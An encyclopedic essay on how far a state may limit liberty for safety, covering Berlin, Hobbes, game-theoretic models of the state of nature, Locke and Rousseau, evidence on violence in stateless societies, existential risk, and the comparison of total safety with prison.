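# Freedom and safety: how far a state may limit liberty to prevent catastrophe

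## The question and its terms

How far a state may limit people's liberty to keep them safe is a central question in political philosophy. It arises whenever a government forbids or licenses activities, or watches or detains people, for protection. Seventeenth-century writers such as Thomas Hobbes and John Locke were concerned with civil war and violent neighbours. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, lawyers and philosophers asked the question about terrorism. A newer and smaller literature is about catastrophes that could kill much of humanity, including some that a handful of people might one day be able to cause. The threat to safety is far greater in these cases, and some authors are willing to consider far heavier restrictions.

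### The argument from two extremes

A short argument lies behind much of this discussion:

1. If nobody limits what people may do, people are at one another's mercy, and that condition is unacceptable.
2. If the state protects people perfectly, it has to keep them in something like the conditions of a prison, and that condition is unacceptable too.
3. Every possible arrangement is one of these two or lies somewhere between them.
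4. At least one possible arrangement is acceptable.
5. Therefore every acceptable arrangement lies between the extremes: it limits liberty somewhere, and it leaves some liberty standing.

Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) attributes a closely related argument to the classical English political philosophers. They supposed that unlimited freedom would let everyone interfere with everyone else at will, leading either to chaos or to the strong suppressing the liberties of the weak. They were therefore willing to restrict freedom, partly for the sake of other goods and partly for the sake of freedom itself. But they also held that a minimum area of personal freedom must survive, because people give up some liberty to preserve the rest, and "total self-surrender is self-defeating". This second step differs from premise 2 because Berlin's point concerns the purpose of the surrender, so it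 would hold even if the prison were comfortable.

In a 1962 television interview, transcribed on the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty* page, Berlin named only two adequate reasons for controlling people. One is that people need goods besides freedom, such as security, peace or culture. The other is that a person with too much freedom deprives others of theirs, as a pike does in a pond of carp. He added that curtailing freedom is not itself freedom. A limit may be fully justified and still be a loss of freedom, so anyone who defends it should explain what it achieves.

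People sometimes take more from the argument than it proves. Suppose, for simplicity, that all arrangements can be ordered by their degree of control, *x*, from 0 (no limits) to 1 (total control), and let *V*(*x*) be how good it is to live under each. *V*(0) and *V*(1) are low by premises 1 and 2, but nothing follows about *V*(0.5). A state that can lock people up at will but is too corrupt or weak to protect them from violence falls somewhere in the middle, and its subjects may be worse off than people at either end. Premise 4 implies that some point between 0 and 1 is good, but the best one could be at 0.05 or 0.95, and *V* could have several peaks.

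Ranking states on a single scale of how much they restrict liberty is a simplification, because two states may restrict their citizens to the same degree while one controls the sale of dangerous pathogens and the other controls newspapers.

The thinkers Berlin discusses show how little the argument settles. Locke, Adam Smith and, in some moods, John Stuart Mill wanted a large private area that no authority could enter. Hobbes and the conservatives who agreed with him wanted much more central control. According to Berlin, both camps accepted that some part of life must stay outside social control. Both could therefore have accepted the five lines above and still disagreed about where to draw the boundary, which Berlin called "a matter of argument, indeed of haggling". A minister who defends a new power of detention by describing life without government has argued for having a government, but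 not for that particular power.

### Two ways of losing liberty

Berlin's lecture also supplied the most common definition of the liberty at stake. Negative liberty is the absence of interference, by other people or the state, with what a person could otherwise do. Only human interference counts, so it would be odd to call someone coerced because they cannot jump ten feet into the air. Civil liberties are a narrower set of legal freedoms held against the state, such as speech, movement, privacy and freedom from detention without trial. A parking ban and a power of indefinite detention both reduce negative liberty, but only the second takes away a civil liberty. This is one reason why counting restrictions is a poor way to measure how much freedom a country has lost.

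A rival tradition, which philosophers call republicanism (unrelated to the American party), defines freedom as the absence of domination. To be dominated is to be subject to someone's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not they use it. The philosopher Philip Pettit has done most to develop this idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains it with the example of a slave who has a kind master who leaves him alone. If liberty is simply non-interference, this slave has a good deal of it, and gains more as he learns to keep on his master's good side. Republicans find that conclusion absurd. They think the slave is unfree simply because his master can interfere whenever he likes.

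A law that is never used shows the difference between negative and republican liberty. Suppose a parliament allows a minister to detain, without charge, anyone the minister considers dangerous, and after ten years the minister has detained nobody. Measured by actual interference, negative liberty has not changed, but on the republican view everyone lost liberty on the day the law came into force. Joseph Priestley reasoned this way about the lightly governed American colonies in 1769, arguing that the same power that let the English compel colonists to pay one penny could compel them to pay their last.

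The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003, revised June 2026) details how defenders of negative liberty answer this. They argue that a person's freedom depends partly on how probable it is that others would stop their future acts, and on which combinations of acts remain open to them. The unused law makes detention more probable. It may also mean that a citizen can no longer both criticise the minister and be sure of staying out of prison. So the law does reduce negative liberty, by an amount that depends on how likely the minister is to use it.

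Republicans reply that the probability of interference is the wrong measure, because a person with a kind master still has a master. They want it to be impossible for anyone to interfere, or at least to do so with impunity. Critics point out that no society makes it impossible for strangers to attack one another, or for a large enough group to gang up on anyone, so if the mere possibility of interference destroys freedom, nobody has ever been free. According to the encyclopedia, whether republicans have found a distinct kind of liberty remains an open question.

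A minister of good character reduces the loss of freedom if that loss lies in the probability of detention, but only a check reduces it if it lies in the minister's unchecked power. Some republicans ask for effective rules that everyone concerned knows, while others ask for control by the people over whom the official holds power. With a sufficient check, the same discretion might involve no domination, although each detention would still interfere with someone. The two measures can therefore also diverge when there is interference without domination. A community that regulated daily life to the last detail, always by known and impartial rules, would contain little domination and hardly any freedom of choice. Most people would not want to live there, so non-interference seems to have some value of its own.

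This matters particularly for powers to prevent rare disasters, since officials would leave many of them unused for years. Someone who counts only actual interferences will conclude that such powers take away almost no liberty.

### Safety and security

Security has had much less attention than liberty. In *Safety and security*, a 2012 chapter, Waldron complained that people who talk of trading liberty for security are careful about what "liberty" means but give almost no care to "security". In a longer version, published in the *Nebraska Law Review* in 2006, Waldron reported searching two leading journals of political philosophy and finding seventy articles with "liberty" or "freedom" in the title and none with "security".

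Waldron starts from what he calls the "pure safety" conception. On this view, a person is more secure when they are less likely to be killed or injured, and a population is more secure when this is true of many of its members. He treats physical safety as the core of the concept and rejects attempts to replace it with gentler ideas such as communal solidarity. But he thinks the pure safety conception leaves out most of what people want when they ask for security.

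Defining security as physical safety alone leaves out people's way of life. People who avoid every attack by cowering in sealed rooms are safe, but nobody would call them secure. The same is true of people who keep up their daily routines but give up careers, education or raising a family. The definition also leaves out assurance. Two people may both survive a dangerous year, but if one could count on surviving and the other spent the year in terror, only the first could use that safety to make plans. Waldron takes this idea from Jeremy Bentham, who argued that property is worth little to owners who cannot rely on keeping it.

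Whether security includes freedom from fear is a harder question. Waldron imagines that Americans in 2006 feared terrorism as much as the frequency of attacks in Israel would have warranted. He asks whether their government should have adopted measures suited to Israel to calm them. Refusing seems condescending to people whose fear is real, but agreeing could mean harming others, for instance if the public would relax only once the state had locked up all young Muslim men. Waldron includes freedom from fear in the concept of security and accepts this difficulty. A narrower definition avoids part of it. Under this definition, safety is a low probability of death or serious harm, and security is safety together with justified confidence that it will last, so that people can plan their lives on it. Groundless fear is then still bad, but soothing it does not in itself make anyone more secure.

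It also matters whose security a policy protects. A government might try to make as many people as possible secure, even if that endangers a few, or it might owe everyone a guaranteed minimum of security. These aims conflict when protecting some people endangers others. Waldron's example is a policy of shooting suspected terrorists on sight, which may lower the risk for most residents while raising it sharply for those who resemble the suspects. Economists often class defence and policing as public goods, meaning that nobody can be excluded from the benefit and one person's enjoyment takes nothing from another's. Waldron thinks this is somewhat misleading because, although everyone may share the benefit of belonging to a country that nobody attacks, its defences can make some people much safer than others.

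The vagueness of the word "security" matters because people give things up for it. Wolfendale notes in *The concept of security in political violence* that over the past hundred years people have invoked security to justify war, revolution, torture, assassinations and invasions. Part of the danger is that people can easily switch meanings halfway through an argument. A government can introduce a measure because the probability of attack is high, then cite a calmer public as proof that the measure worked, although people can feel calmer without an attack becoming less likely. It can also promise security to "the country" and deliver it to the majority at the expense of a minority.

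Nobody can enjoy rights without security, but Waldron argues that it doesn't follow that security must always come first. A necessary condition is worth supplying only if the other conditions can also be met. Astronaut training is necessary for visiting the moon, but a person who will never be sent there has no reason to begin it. And if security is valuable for the sake of rights, it makes no sense to devote all our resources to security and none to the rights themselves.

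The fuller concept also changes what must be weighed on each side. People rely on routines such as search warrants, early hearings and legal representation, so a state that suspends them disrupts part of the way of life it claims to protect. Waldron has doubts about the simpler pictures of a trade-off, but he does not conclude that the conflict between liberty and security disappears. Assured liberty and assured safety can still conflict, and some people may have to give up much more than others.

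### Crime, terrorism and catastrophe

Waldron wrote with terrorism in mind. A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills a large share of humanity or does comparable lasting damage. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity's future is permanently lost. The philosopher Nick Bostrom devised the standard classification of these risks. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) rates a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its severity (how badly it would affect them) and its probability. A fatal car crash is as severe as possible for one person, genocide for a whole group, and an existential catastrophe for all, or almost all, future generations.

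Human extinction is the obvious example, but Greaves (2023) argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that a definition based on extinction alone would be too narrow. Humanity might survive a nuclear war or a pandemic in small numbers, at subsistence level, and never rebuild an advanced civilisation. An oppressive regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world. The second case complicates the present question, because a state that limited liberty far enough in the name of protection could itself become such a regime.

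Philosophers disagree about how much worse it would be for a catastrophe to end humanity than to leave some survivors. Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would end a history that might last another billion years. His ranking depends on how much weight we give to the lives of future people, and Greaves points out that some theories of population ethics may not support it. Whichever view is right, either war would be a disaster of a different order from any crime.

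In *The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer (2020) roughly compares how many people individuals, terrorists and governments have been able to kill. A violent individual sometimes kills several people. Terrorists have killed hundreds, and in one extreme case thousands. He argues that, until now, only governments have been able to kill more than that.

Societies have also recovered from such losses, although the victims have not. Bostrom notes that the two world wars, the Holocaust and the Spanish flu pandemic scarcely register on a graph of world population over the past century. Survivors of a catastrophe that killed most of humanity might be able to rebuild, perhaps over centuries, but an existential catastrophe by definition allows no recovery.

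The difference that most directly affects policy is that a state can learn from lesser harms but not from extinction, which would leave no one to apply the lesson. A legislature can relax its bail laws, count burglaries for five years and change its mind. Terrorist attacks are rarer, but investigators can study each one. Bostrom's earlier paper, *Existential risks*, observes that attitudes to familiar hazards, from epidemics to world wars, developed through trial and error. Humanity has survived hundreds of thousands of years of natural hazards, which is some evidence that the risk from them is small, but it has no such record with technologies that do not yet exist. By 2013, people who had studied the total existential risk for this century typically put it between 10 and 20 per cent, though Bostrom conceded that such figures rest heavily on subjective judgment.

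Without such feedback, a state that waits for proof of an existential danger may wait too long, while a state that acts early will find it hard to show that its restrictions were needed. A century without catastrophe would look the same whether the restrictions had worked or the danger had never been real. An event that killed everyone would come closer than terrorism to threatening all people alike, so preventing it would be close to a true public good. But to prevent it, the state would search or watch particular people or bar them from their work, and some would lose far more liberty than others.

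## Total freedom and the state of nature

The argument from two extremes begins with the claim that life is unacceptable if nobody limits what anyone may do. The best-known defence of that claim is Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes had lived through the political breakdown that led to the English Civil War. He thought life in a state of nature, where people have no common authority over them, would be so bad that they should accept an absolute ruler to escape it.

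### Hobbes's argument

Hobbes starts from the claim that people are roughly equal in ability. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but even the weakest can kill the strongest by secret scheming or with others' help, so nobody is strong enough to feel safe. Because people have similar abilities, they have similar hopes of getting what they want. When two people want the same thing and cannot share it, they become enemies. A farmer with good land should expect others to join forces to take it and perhaps kill him, and whoever takes it then faces the same danger from the next group.

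Hobbes calls this cause of conflict competition. Distrust, which he calls diffidence, makes the conflict much worse. A person who knows that others may attack can best protect himself by striking first and subduing people until nobody can threaten him. Even someone who wants a quiet life has reason to do this, because some people enjoy conquest and will eventually overrun anyone who only defends. The remaining cause is glory, or concern for reputation. People want others to value them as highly as they value themselves, and where no authority restrains them they will fight over a word, a smile or a difference of opinion.

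Hobbes uses "war" to mean any period in which people know that others are ready to fight and have no assurance to the contrary, even if nobody is fighting. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. In his account, this insecurity alone stops people from planting, building or trading, because they have no hope of keeping the results, and it makes life "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

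Hobbes did not claim that the whole world had ever lived like this. His examples were civil wars, the indigenous peoples of America (many of whom, he wrongly supposed, had no government beyond the family) and the rulers of states, whom he compared to gladiators watching one another with their weapons raised. He also asked sceptics why they locked their doors at night, and their chests even against their own children and servants, when their country had laws and armed officers.

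Chapter 14 adds that people in the state of nature have a right to do whatever they judge necessary to stay alive. Almost anything might turn out to be necessary, so everyone has a right to everything, "even to one another's body". This right is only a permission, so a farmer's neighbour has no duty to leave the harvest alone and has as much right to it as the farmer does. Reason therefore requires people to seek peace where they can hope for it. They should give up the right to everything only if others will too, because a person who disarms alone becomes prey. They should keep only as much liberty against others as they would allow others against themselves.

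This condition is hard to meet because somebody has to keep their side of the bargain first. Hobbes argues that in the state of nature, that person has no assurance that the other will follow. Promises are too weak to restrain ambition and greed unless people also fear a power that can compel them. In chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, he rejects some lesser remedies. A small alliance gives little protection, because a few extra fighters on the other side can defeat it. The members of a large crowd hinder one another if they all follow their own judgment. People who choose a commander for a single war fall out again once they have won it.

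Hobbes thinks the only remedy left is for everyone to agree with everyone else to authorise a sovereign, either one person or one assembly, to act for them all in matters of peace and safety, using their combined strength. Each person gains mainly from what the others give up. The right to everything was worth little while everybody held it, and a sovereign who punishes attackers makes it safe to be the first to keep a promise.

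### The argument as a game

Since the 1960s, philosophers have used game theory to check whether war follows from Hobbes's assumptions. John Rawls and David Gauthier took the state of nature to be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two neighbours must each choose between keeping the peace and striking first. The payoffs below come from Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt* (2001). Each cell gives the first neighbour's payoff, then the second's.

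| Prisoner's dilemma | Second keeps the peace | Second strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| **First keeps the peace** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First strikes first** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The first neighbour does better by striking whether the second keeps the peace (4 rather than 3) or strikes (2 rather than 1). The second neighbour is in the same position, so both strike and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had from peace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) states the general condition: the dilemma arises whenever *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, where *T* is the payoff from striking a peaceful neighbour, *R* from mutual peace, *P* from mutual attack and *S* from keeping the peace when attacked.

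Trust does not help in this game, because even someone certain that a neighbour would keep the peace would still attack. If a state reduces an attacker's payoff by more than 1, keeping the peace becomes the better choice whatever the other person does.

Hobbes, however, wrote that some people would happily live within modest bounds if others let them. Such people prefer mutual peace to a successful attack. Moehler (2009), in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, argues that Hobbes's reasoning fits a different game. Skyrms calls it the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who need one another to catch a deer, although any of them could catch a hare alone. In Skyrms's version a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a share of the deer is worth 4, and hunting deer alone brings nothing. Applied to the two neighbours, the payoffs are:

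| Assurance game | Second keeps the peace | Second strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| **First keeps the peace** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First strikes first** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Peace is now stable, because neither neighbour gains by striking if the other keeps the peace, but war is stable too. Someone who thinks the other will keep the peace with probability *p* expects 4*p* from peace and 3 from striking, so peace is better only if *p* is above 3/4. If each neighbour thinks the other is as likely to strike as to keep the peace, both will strike, although both would rather live in peace.

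The state also has a different task in an assurance game. It has to give people reason to trust one another, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it has to deter people who want to attack. Punishment is only one way to build that trust. A penalty of 2 for striking lowers the confidence people need in one another from 3/4 to 1/4, but a history of peaceful dealings might also work. Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, think the assurance game is a poor model of Hobbes for this reason. Hobbes believed he had proved that war must come, but the game does not show this, because real neighbours can talk, signal their intentions or move in turn.

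People in Hobbes's state of nature also differ from one another. Dodds and Shoemaker (2002), in *Why We Can't All Just Get Along*, distinguish dominators, who play as if in a prisoner's dilemma, from moderates, who play as if in an assurance game. A few dominators can draw everyone into war if moderates cannot tell who they are. For example, suppose a population of a hundred includes ten dominators who always attack. Twenty cautious moderates will attack if at least a tenth of the population does, thirty more if a quarter does, and the other forty if half does. The ten dominators bring in the first twenty moderates, those thirty attackers bring in the next thirty, and those sixty bring in the last forty, so all ninety moderates end up at war even though they wanted peace.

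Theorists disagree about how many dominators it takes to cause war. Schaefer and Sohn discuss a model by Hun Chung in which war is certain only if dominators are a significant share of the population or people value their own lives extremely highly. In Peter Vanderschraaf's computer simulations, even a tiny share of dominators leads to general war, but there is no war without them. Schaefer and Sohn's own model relies instead on people's concern for their standing relative to others and their uncertainty about how much others care about theirs.

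Most neighbours meet more than once, which improves the prospects for peace. Hobbes imagines a "Foole" who thinks it rational to break agreements whenever that pays. He replies that nobody will knowingly let such a person into the alliances he needs to survive. Skyrms illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma above, assuming a 60 per cent chance after each meeting that the two people will meet again. If each cooperates until the other cheats, and never cooperates after that, each can expect a total payoff of 7.5. Someone who always cheats can expect 7 against such a cooperator, who can expect 4. Two people who always cheat can expect 5 each.

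Repetition therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which cheating is no longer the best response to every strategy. But with these figures, cooperating is the better choice only if the other person is more than two-thirds likely to be a cooperator. People could keep the peace without a sovereign, but whether they would depends on facts about them that can't be derived from the game.

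### Whether unlimited freedom defeats itself

Hobbes defends limits on liberty for the sake of safety, but others, including Berlin, defend them for the sake of liberty itself, because one person's unlimited freedom can destroy another's. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper called this argument the paradox of freedom. Freedom without limits leads to very great restraint, because it leaves the bully free to enslave the meek. Popper concluded that the state should limit freedom to some extent so that the law can protect everyone's freedom.

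Two people cannot both be free from all interference and free to do whatever they like if one of them would like to tie the other up. It is therefore logically impossible for everyone to have total negative liberty, so "total freedom" can only mean that no authority forbids anything. Whether bullies would then enslave the meek depends on how common bullies are and on whether the meek can defend themselves or leave.

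Popper credited Immanuel Kant with the solution. According to Kant's *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), an action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law. Kant thought that coercion was consistent with freedom when it removed an obstacle to freedom, as when police stop a kidnapper. Berlin would say that the kidnapper still loses some liberty, though justifiably.

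Kant argues that people would need a state even if none of them were violent. Well-meaning neighbours will still disagree about where a boundary runs, and without a common judge each can only impose their own opinion on the other. This resembles the republican worry about domination.

Kant's principle rules out laws that give some people more freedom than others, but it leaves open how much freedom everyone should have. A ban on all private cars and a rule that everyone must drive on the left both treat drivers equally. Kant had earlier written of a constitution that allows the greatest possible human freedom, and that standard would favour the driving rule. But applying it more generally requires a way to compare the total liberty that different laws produce.

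Hillel Steiner argues in *An Essay on Rights* (1994) that total freedom never changes. In his view, a person is unfree to do something only if others make it impossible. Every action requires control of some space and physical things, so when one person loses control of a field to another, the second gains the freedom the first loses. He concludes that laws can redistribute freedom but cannot change the total.

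Ian Carter rejects this conclusion in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). He argues that people's freedom depends on what others would actually do. If two people could each keep the other off a field but neither would, both are free to walk across it. If they become enemies and block each other's way, both lose that freedom and neither gains the use of the field. So a society's total liberty can rise or fall, and a law that stopped them from blocking each other might increase it.

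If Steiner is right, no government can justify a restriction by claiming that it increases liberty overall. It would have to argue that the restriction distributes liberty more fairly, or protects liberties that matter more. Opponents of government cannot appeal to total liberty either, because on his view the state of nature contains no more of it than a police state. Carter's view is compatible with Popper's conclusion, but a law's defenders must still show that it prevents more interference than it imposes.

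### Locke, Rousseau and the anarchists

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) describes a much less frightening state of nature. Locke thought that people without a government would still be under a moral law forbidding them to harm one another's life, health, liberty or possessions, and that anyone could punish those who broke it. War begins only when someone uses force without right. But people judge their own cases, so they punish too harshly and the people they punish retaliate. They lack a settled law, an impartial judge and a reliable power to carry out judgments. Locke thought this was reason enough to set up a government, but only one that supplied these three things.

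Hobbes and Locke disagree about how bad life without government would be, and this affects how much state power each would accept. The better life is without a state, the more a state must offer before people have reason to accept it. Hobbes thought that the burdens of even the most oppressive government were slight compared with the miseries of civil war, so he would prefer almost any state to none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* notes that Locke preferred the state of nature to subjection to an absolute ruler's arbitrary power.

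Jean-Jacques Rousseau objected that Hobbes had described people already shaped by society, but without a government. In the *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), he imagined the earliest humans as solitary, with few needs and a natural pity for others. They had no property to fight over and no reputation to defend. Rivalry came later, with settled life and private property. It led to so much conflict that the rich persuaded the poor to accept laws that mainly protected the rich.

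If Rousseau is right, Hobbes was wrong to treat the desire for glory as part of human nature. That does not make it safe to abolish the state now, because people already have property and care about their standing. Rousseau thought that a violent period came just before the first governments. His account suggests that a society could reduce conflict by reducing inequality as well as by policing.

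Anarchists deny that order requires a state. In *Community, Anarchy and Liberty* (1982), the political theorist Michael Taylor argued that small, stable and fairly equal communities can keep order through gossip, ridicule, the withdrawal of help and the threat of retaliation. Skyrms's work with Robin Pemantle suggests one way cooperation could spread. If people pair up at random, a population that hunts hare usually keeps doing so. But if people can quickly learn whom to deal with, the stag hunters find one another and prosper, and others begin to copy them.

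Medieval Iceland, a larger example, had laws and courts but no executive, so people who won a case had to enforce the judgment themselves or get others to help. The system lasted from about 930 to 1262, although its final decades were violent, as a few powerful families fought for control.

The people in all these examples still live under limits. Ridicule and ostracism restrict what a person can do, and in a village they may be more restrictive than a distant government. The anarchists disagree with Hobbes about who should enforce the limits. Their methods work best where people know one another and expect to keep meeting, and are less reliable among millions of strangers. Hume, whom Skyrms quotes, thought that two neighbours could easily agree to drain a shared meadow but that a thousand people could not.

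### Violent death in stateless societies

Hobbes had little evidence about how people without states lived. The archaeologist Lawrence Keeley collected much more in *War Before Civilization* (1996), and estimated that a typical tribal society lost about 0.5 per cent of its population to war each year. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker drew on Keeley's work and other studies. Across 21 archaeological sites, violence caused an average of 15 per cent of deaths. In the stateless societies that anthropologists had observed, war killed an average of 524 people per 100,000 each year. Pinker's figure for the whole world in the twentieth century was about 60 per 100,000 each year, including deaths from genocides and man-made famines.

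In *Pinker's List* (2013), the anthropologist Brian Ferguson challenged the archaeological figures. He argued that the sites were unusually violent and unrepresentative, that the list included some of them twice, and that several cases rested on a single violent death. In earlier work, he had argued that contact with expanding states often worsened warfare among stateless peoples by bringing new weapons, trade and disease. Anthropologists who arrived later may therefore have recorded some violence that states had helped to cause.

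In a 2013 article in *Science*, Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 lethal incidents in 21 societies of mobile foragers. Individuals acting alone were responsible for more than half, and almost two-thirds arose from accidents, family disputes, executions within a group or personal quarrels. They concluded that most of the incidents were homicides and a minority were acts of war.

These findings count against the idea that foraging bands were constantly at war with their neighbours, but they are weaker evidence against Hobbes. His war of every man against every man includes attacks by jealous members of the same band as well as raids by other bands. A count of incidents also does not give a death rate, and a death rate does not measure continual fear, which Hobbes thought was the worst part of the state of nature. People may have few violent deaths because they trust one another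 or because they take great care to avoid one another.

The philosopher Karl Widerquist and the anthropologist Grant McCall question whether prehistory can support the argument at all. In *Prehistoric Myths in Modern Political Philosophy* (2017), they point out that social contract theorists usually claim the state makes everyone better off, including those at the bottom. A lower average rate of violence would not show this. Some stateless societies have kept violence low, and the poorest or most heavily policed people in a modern state may live worse than many foragers did. Widerquist and McCall accept that stateless societies may find it harder than modern states to control violence, but deny that life in them is always intolerable.

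This is a strong objection to any claim that the state benefits every person, but it matters less for deciding whether to keep enforced limits today. A city of several million people cannot go back to foraging, and the record of small bands is weak evidence of what would happen if its police and courts disappeared. Civil wars are closer to that situation, as Hobbes saw, but they are also an imperfect guide because would-be governments do much of the killing. The evidence supports the fairly modest conclusion that large populations of strangers take a serious risk if nobody enforces rules against violence.

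### Why an absolute ruler does not follow

Hobbes drew a much stronger conclusion, that the sovereign's power must be undivided and unlimited. If separate bodies make the laws, judge cases and command the army, they may disagree and bring government to a halt. If the sovereign's power has limits, somebody must decide when the sovereign has crossed them. Letting every subject decide brings back the quarrels of the state of nature. A higher judge with limited power would need another judge above them, and a higher judge with unlimited power would be the real sovereign.

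This argument assumes that every unresolved dispute about authority threatens to become a war. Many countries have lived for generations with courts that can overrule the government and legislatures that can remove it, and most of their disputes end in a ruling or an election. People can obey a court without thinking it infallible, because they expect others to obey it and prefer that to fighting. This is an assurance game, and it can end peacefully without anyone holding unlimited power.

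Hobbes did not manage to remove private judgment either. He thought that people set up a sovereign to protect their lives, so they cannot have agreed to let anyone kill, wound or imprison them without resistance. Even a condemned prisoner may fight the guards. Carvalho (2015) points out in *Liberty and Insecurity in the Criminal Law* that subjects therefore never give the sovereign a right to punish them. They lay down their own right to use force, and the sovereign keeps the one that everybody had in the state of nature. Subjects also cease to owe obedience when the sovereign fails to protect them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if they may judge for themselves when that has happened, they seem never to have fully left the state of nature. Bishop Bramhall, a contemporary, called *Leviathan* a rebel's catechism.

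The game-theoretic versions support a much narrower power than absolute rule. In the first table, any penalty above 1 for striking first is enough to keep the peace. Choosing the subjects' religion or imprisoning critics would not change any of the payoffs that led the neighbours to attack. Hobbes would answer that quarrels over religion and politics also start wars. They sometimes do, but persecution can too, so a ruler who wants to control what people believe needs evidence that this will prevent more violence than it provokes.

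## Total safety and the comparison with prison

Hobbes thought people should accept almost any ruler who could keep them safe from one another. A common reply is that prisoners are safe too. This reply supports the second premise of the argument from two extremes, that a life of perfect protection would be unacceptably like prison. Writers have compared total safety to prison since at least the eighteenth century, but they have drawn different conclusions.

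### Dungeons, prisons and solitary cells

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius had argued that if one man can make himself a slave, a whole people can make itself subject to a king. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau asked what the people would get in return. A defender of absolute monarchy would say civil peace. Rousseau replied that dungeons are peaceful too, and that this is not enough to make anyone want to live in one. He added that the Greeks shut in the Cyclops's cave also lived quietly, "while they were awaiting their turn to be devoured".

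A dungeon can be entirely peaceful and still be a terrible place to live. The cave isn't even safe, because the prisoners' keeper intends to eat them. In the same paragraph, Rousseau asks what subjects gain if their king's wars, his greed and his ministers' conduct hurt them more than their own quarrels would. He also thought no amount of safety could make the bargain valid, because nothing can compensate people for giving up all their liberty, and a master who may demand everything from them owes them nothing under the agreement.

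An American version of the comparison is usually misquoted. In 2019 the conservative organisation Turning Point USA posted an image crediting Dwight Eisenhower with the words "If you want total security, go to prison," followed by the claim that prisoners get food, clothing and medical care, and lack only freedom. Snopes' *Did Eisenhower Say ‘If You Want Total Security, Go to Prison’?* (2019) traced the quotation to a speech he gave in Galveston, Texas, in December 1949, when he was president of Columbia University. The *New York Times* reported him as saying, "If all that Americans want is security, they can go to prison." He said they would have enough to eat, a bed and a roof there, but that an American who wanted to preserve "his dignity and his equality as a human being" must not submit to a dictatorial government.

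Eisenhower did not say "total", and the things he thought prisoners lacked were dignity and equality. By security he meant food and shelter. Time magazine, reviewing his speeches of those years, placed the remark among his warnings about the welfare state and the growth of federal government. People who quote him against police powers are therefore applying the line to a subject he was not discussing. He came closer to that subject in an address to Columbia's graduating class of 1949, where he rejected the belief that a person's "lifelong physical security against every risk is all that matters".

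The libertarian version is about physical safety. *The Libertarian Standard*, a post on the personal blog Eric Peters Autos, argues that if people are safer the more the state infringes their liberties, then "inmates in solitary confinement are safest of all", which the writer considers obviously absurd. He thinks nobody can be safe when a government may do anything to anyone as long as it claims to be protecting people. He compares such a power to the *lettres de cachet* with which French kings imprisoned people without trial. He would let the state use force only against someone who has already harmed another person, and would accept the remaining risk for the sake of liberty.

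### Two arguments in one comparison

The comparison contains an argument about what is valuable and another about what makes people safe. The argument about value runs as follows:

1. A prison could keep the people in it as safe as they would be anywhere else.
2. If safety were the only thing of value, that prison would be as good a place to live as any.
3. It would not be.
4. Therefore safety is not the only thing of value.

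The argument about safety has different premises:

1. If losing liberty always made people safer, prisoners in solitary confinement would be among the safest people alive.
2. They are not.
3. Therefore losing liberty does not always make people safer.

Both arguments are valid, but they rest on opposite assumptions about prison. The argument about value assumes a safe prison, which can be imaginary, so statistics about violence or suicide in real prisons do not count against it. The argument about safety works only if real prisons are dangerous, which a thought experiment cannot show. Eisenhower made only the argument about value, and the blog post relies mostly on the argument about safety. Rousseau made both, using the dungeon for the argument about value and the cave for the argument about safety.

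### A humane society of prisoners

The third premise is the doubtful step in the argument about value. Most people would hate to live in a prison, but perhaps only because real prisons are violent, dirty and shameful. To find out whether anything else is wrong with them, we have to imagine a prison without these faults.

Donelson (2022), in *The Inherent Problem with Mass Incarceration*, imagines a whole country of this kind, where most citizens are in prison at any given time. Its criminal laws are good and its citizens approve of them, but people break them as often as many Americans do, by stealing, driving drunk, lying to the police or cheating on their taxes. The police catch nearly everyone who breaks the law. They treat all groups equally, and no group is poorer or more tempted by crime than the rest. The prisons are safe and clean, with good medical care, no abuse by guards and no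 solitary confinement. Robots and artificial intelligence do the prisoners' work, or a generous work-release programme lets prisoners out to do it, and someone or something raises the children well.

Donelson, a legal philosopher, uses the example to sort the usual criticisms of mass imprisonment. Many critics object to racial bias in arrests and sentencing, overcrowding and violence, or laws that keep former prisoners out of jobs and housing. These are serious wrongs, but the imaginary country has none of them. Other critics object to things the country would still have. Gregg Caruso, for example, thinks all punishment is wrong because nobody has the kind of free will that could justify it. On his view, imprisoning most of the population is wrong only because each individual punishment is wrong. Chad Flanders objects to a state that relies on coercion for obedience when it should be winning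 people's willing support. Donelson replies that, by this reasoning, a country that fined everyone would be just as wrong as one that locked everyone up.

Donelson's own answer starts from Hobbes's point that people in the state of nature are too insecure to farm, build or learn. He reads this as a lack of freedom as well as a lack of comfort. If people set up a state both for safety and for a society of "industry, discovery, and creation", then a state that imprisons most of them has failed to deliver part of what they agreed to. Machines that produced everything the prisoners needed would not fix this, because nature already supplied caves to sleep in and rivers to drink from, and people still wanted a state so that they could make and discover things themselves.

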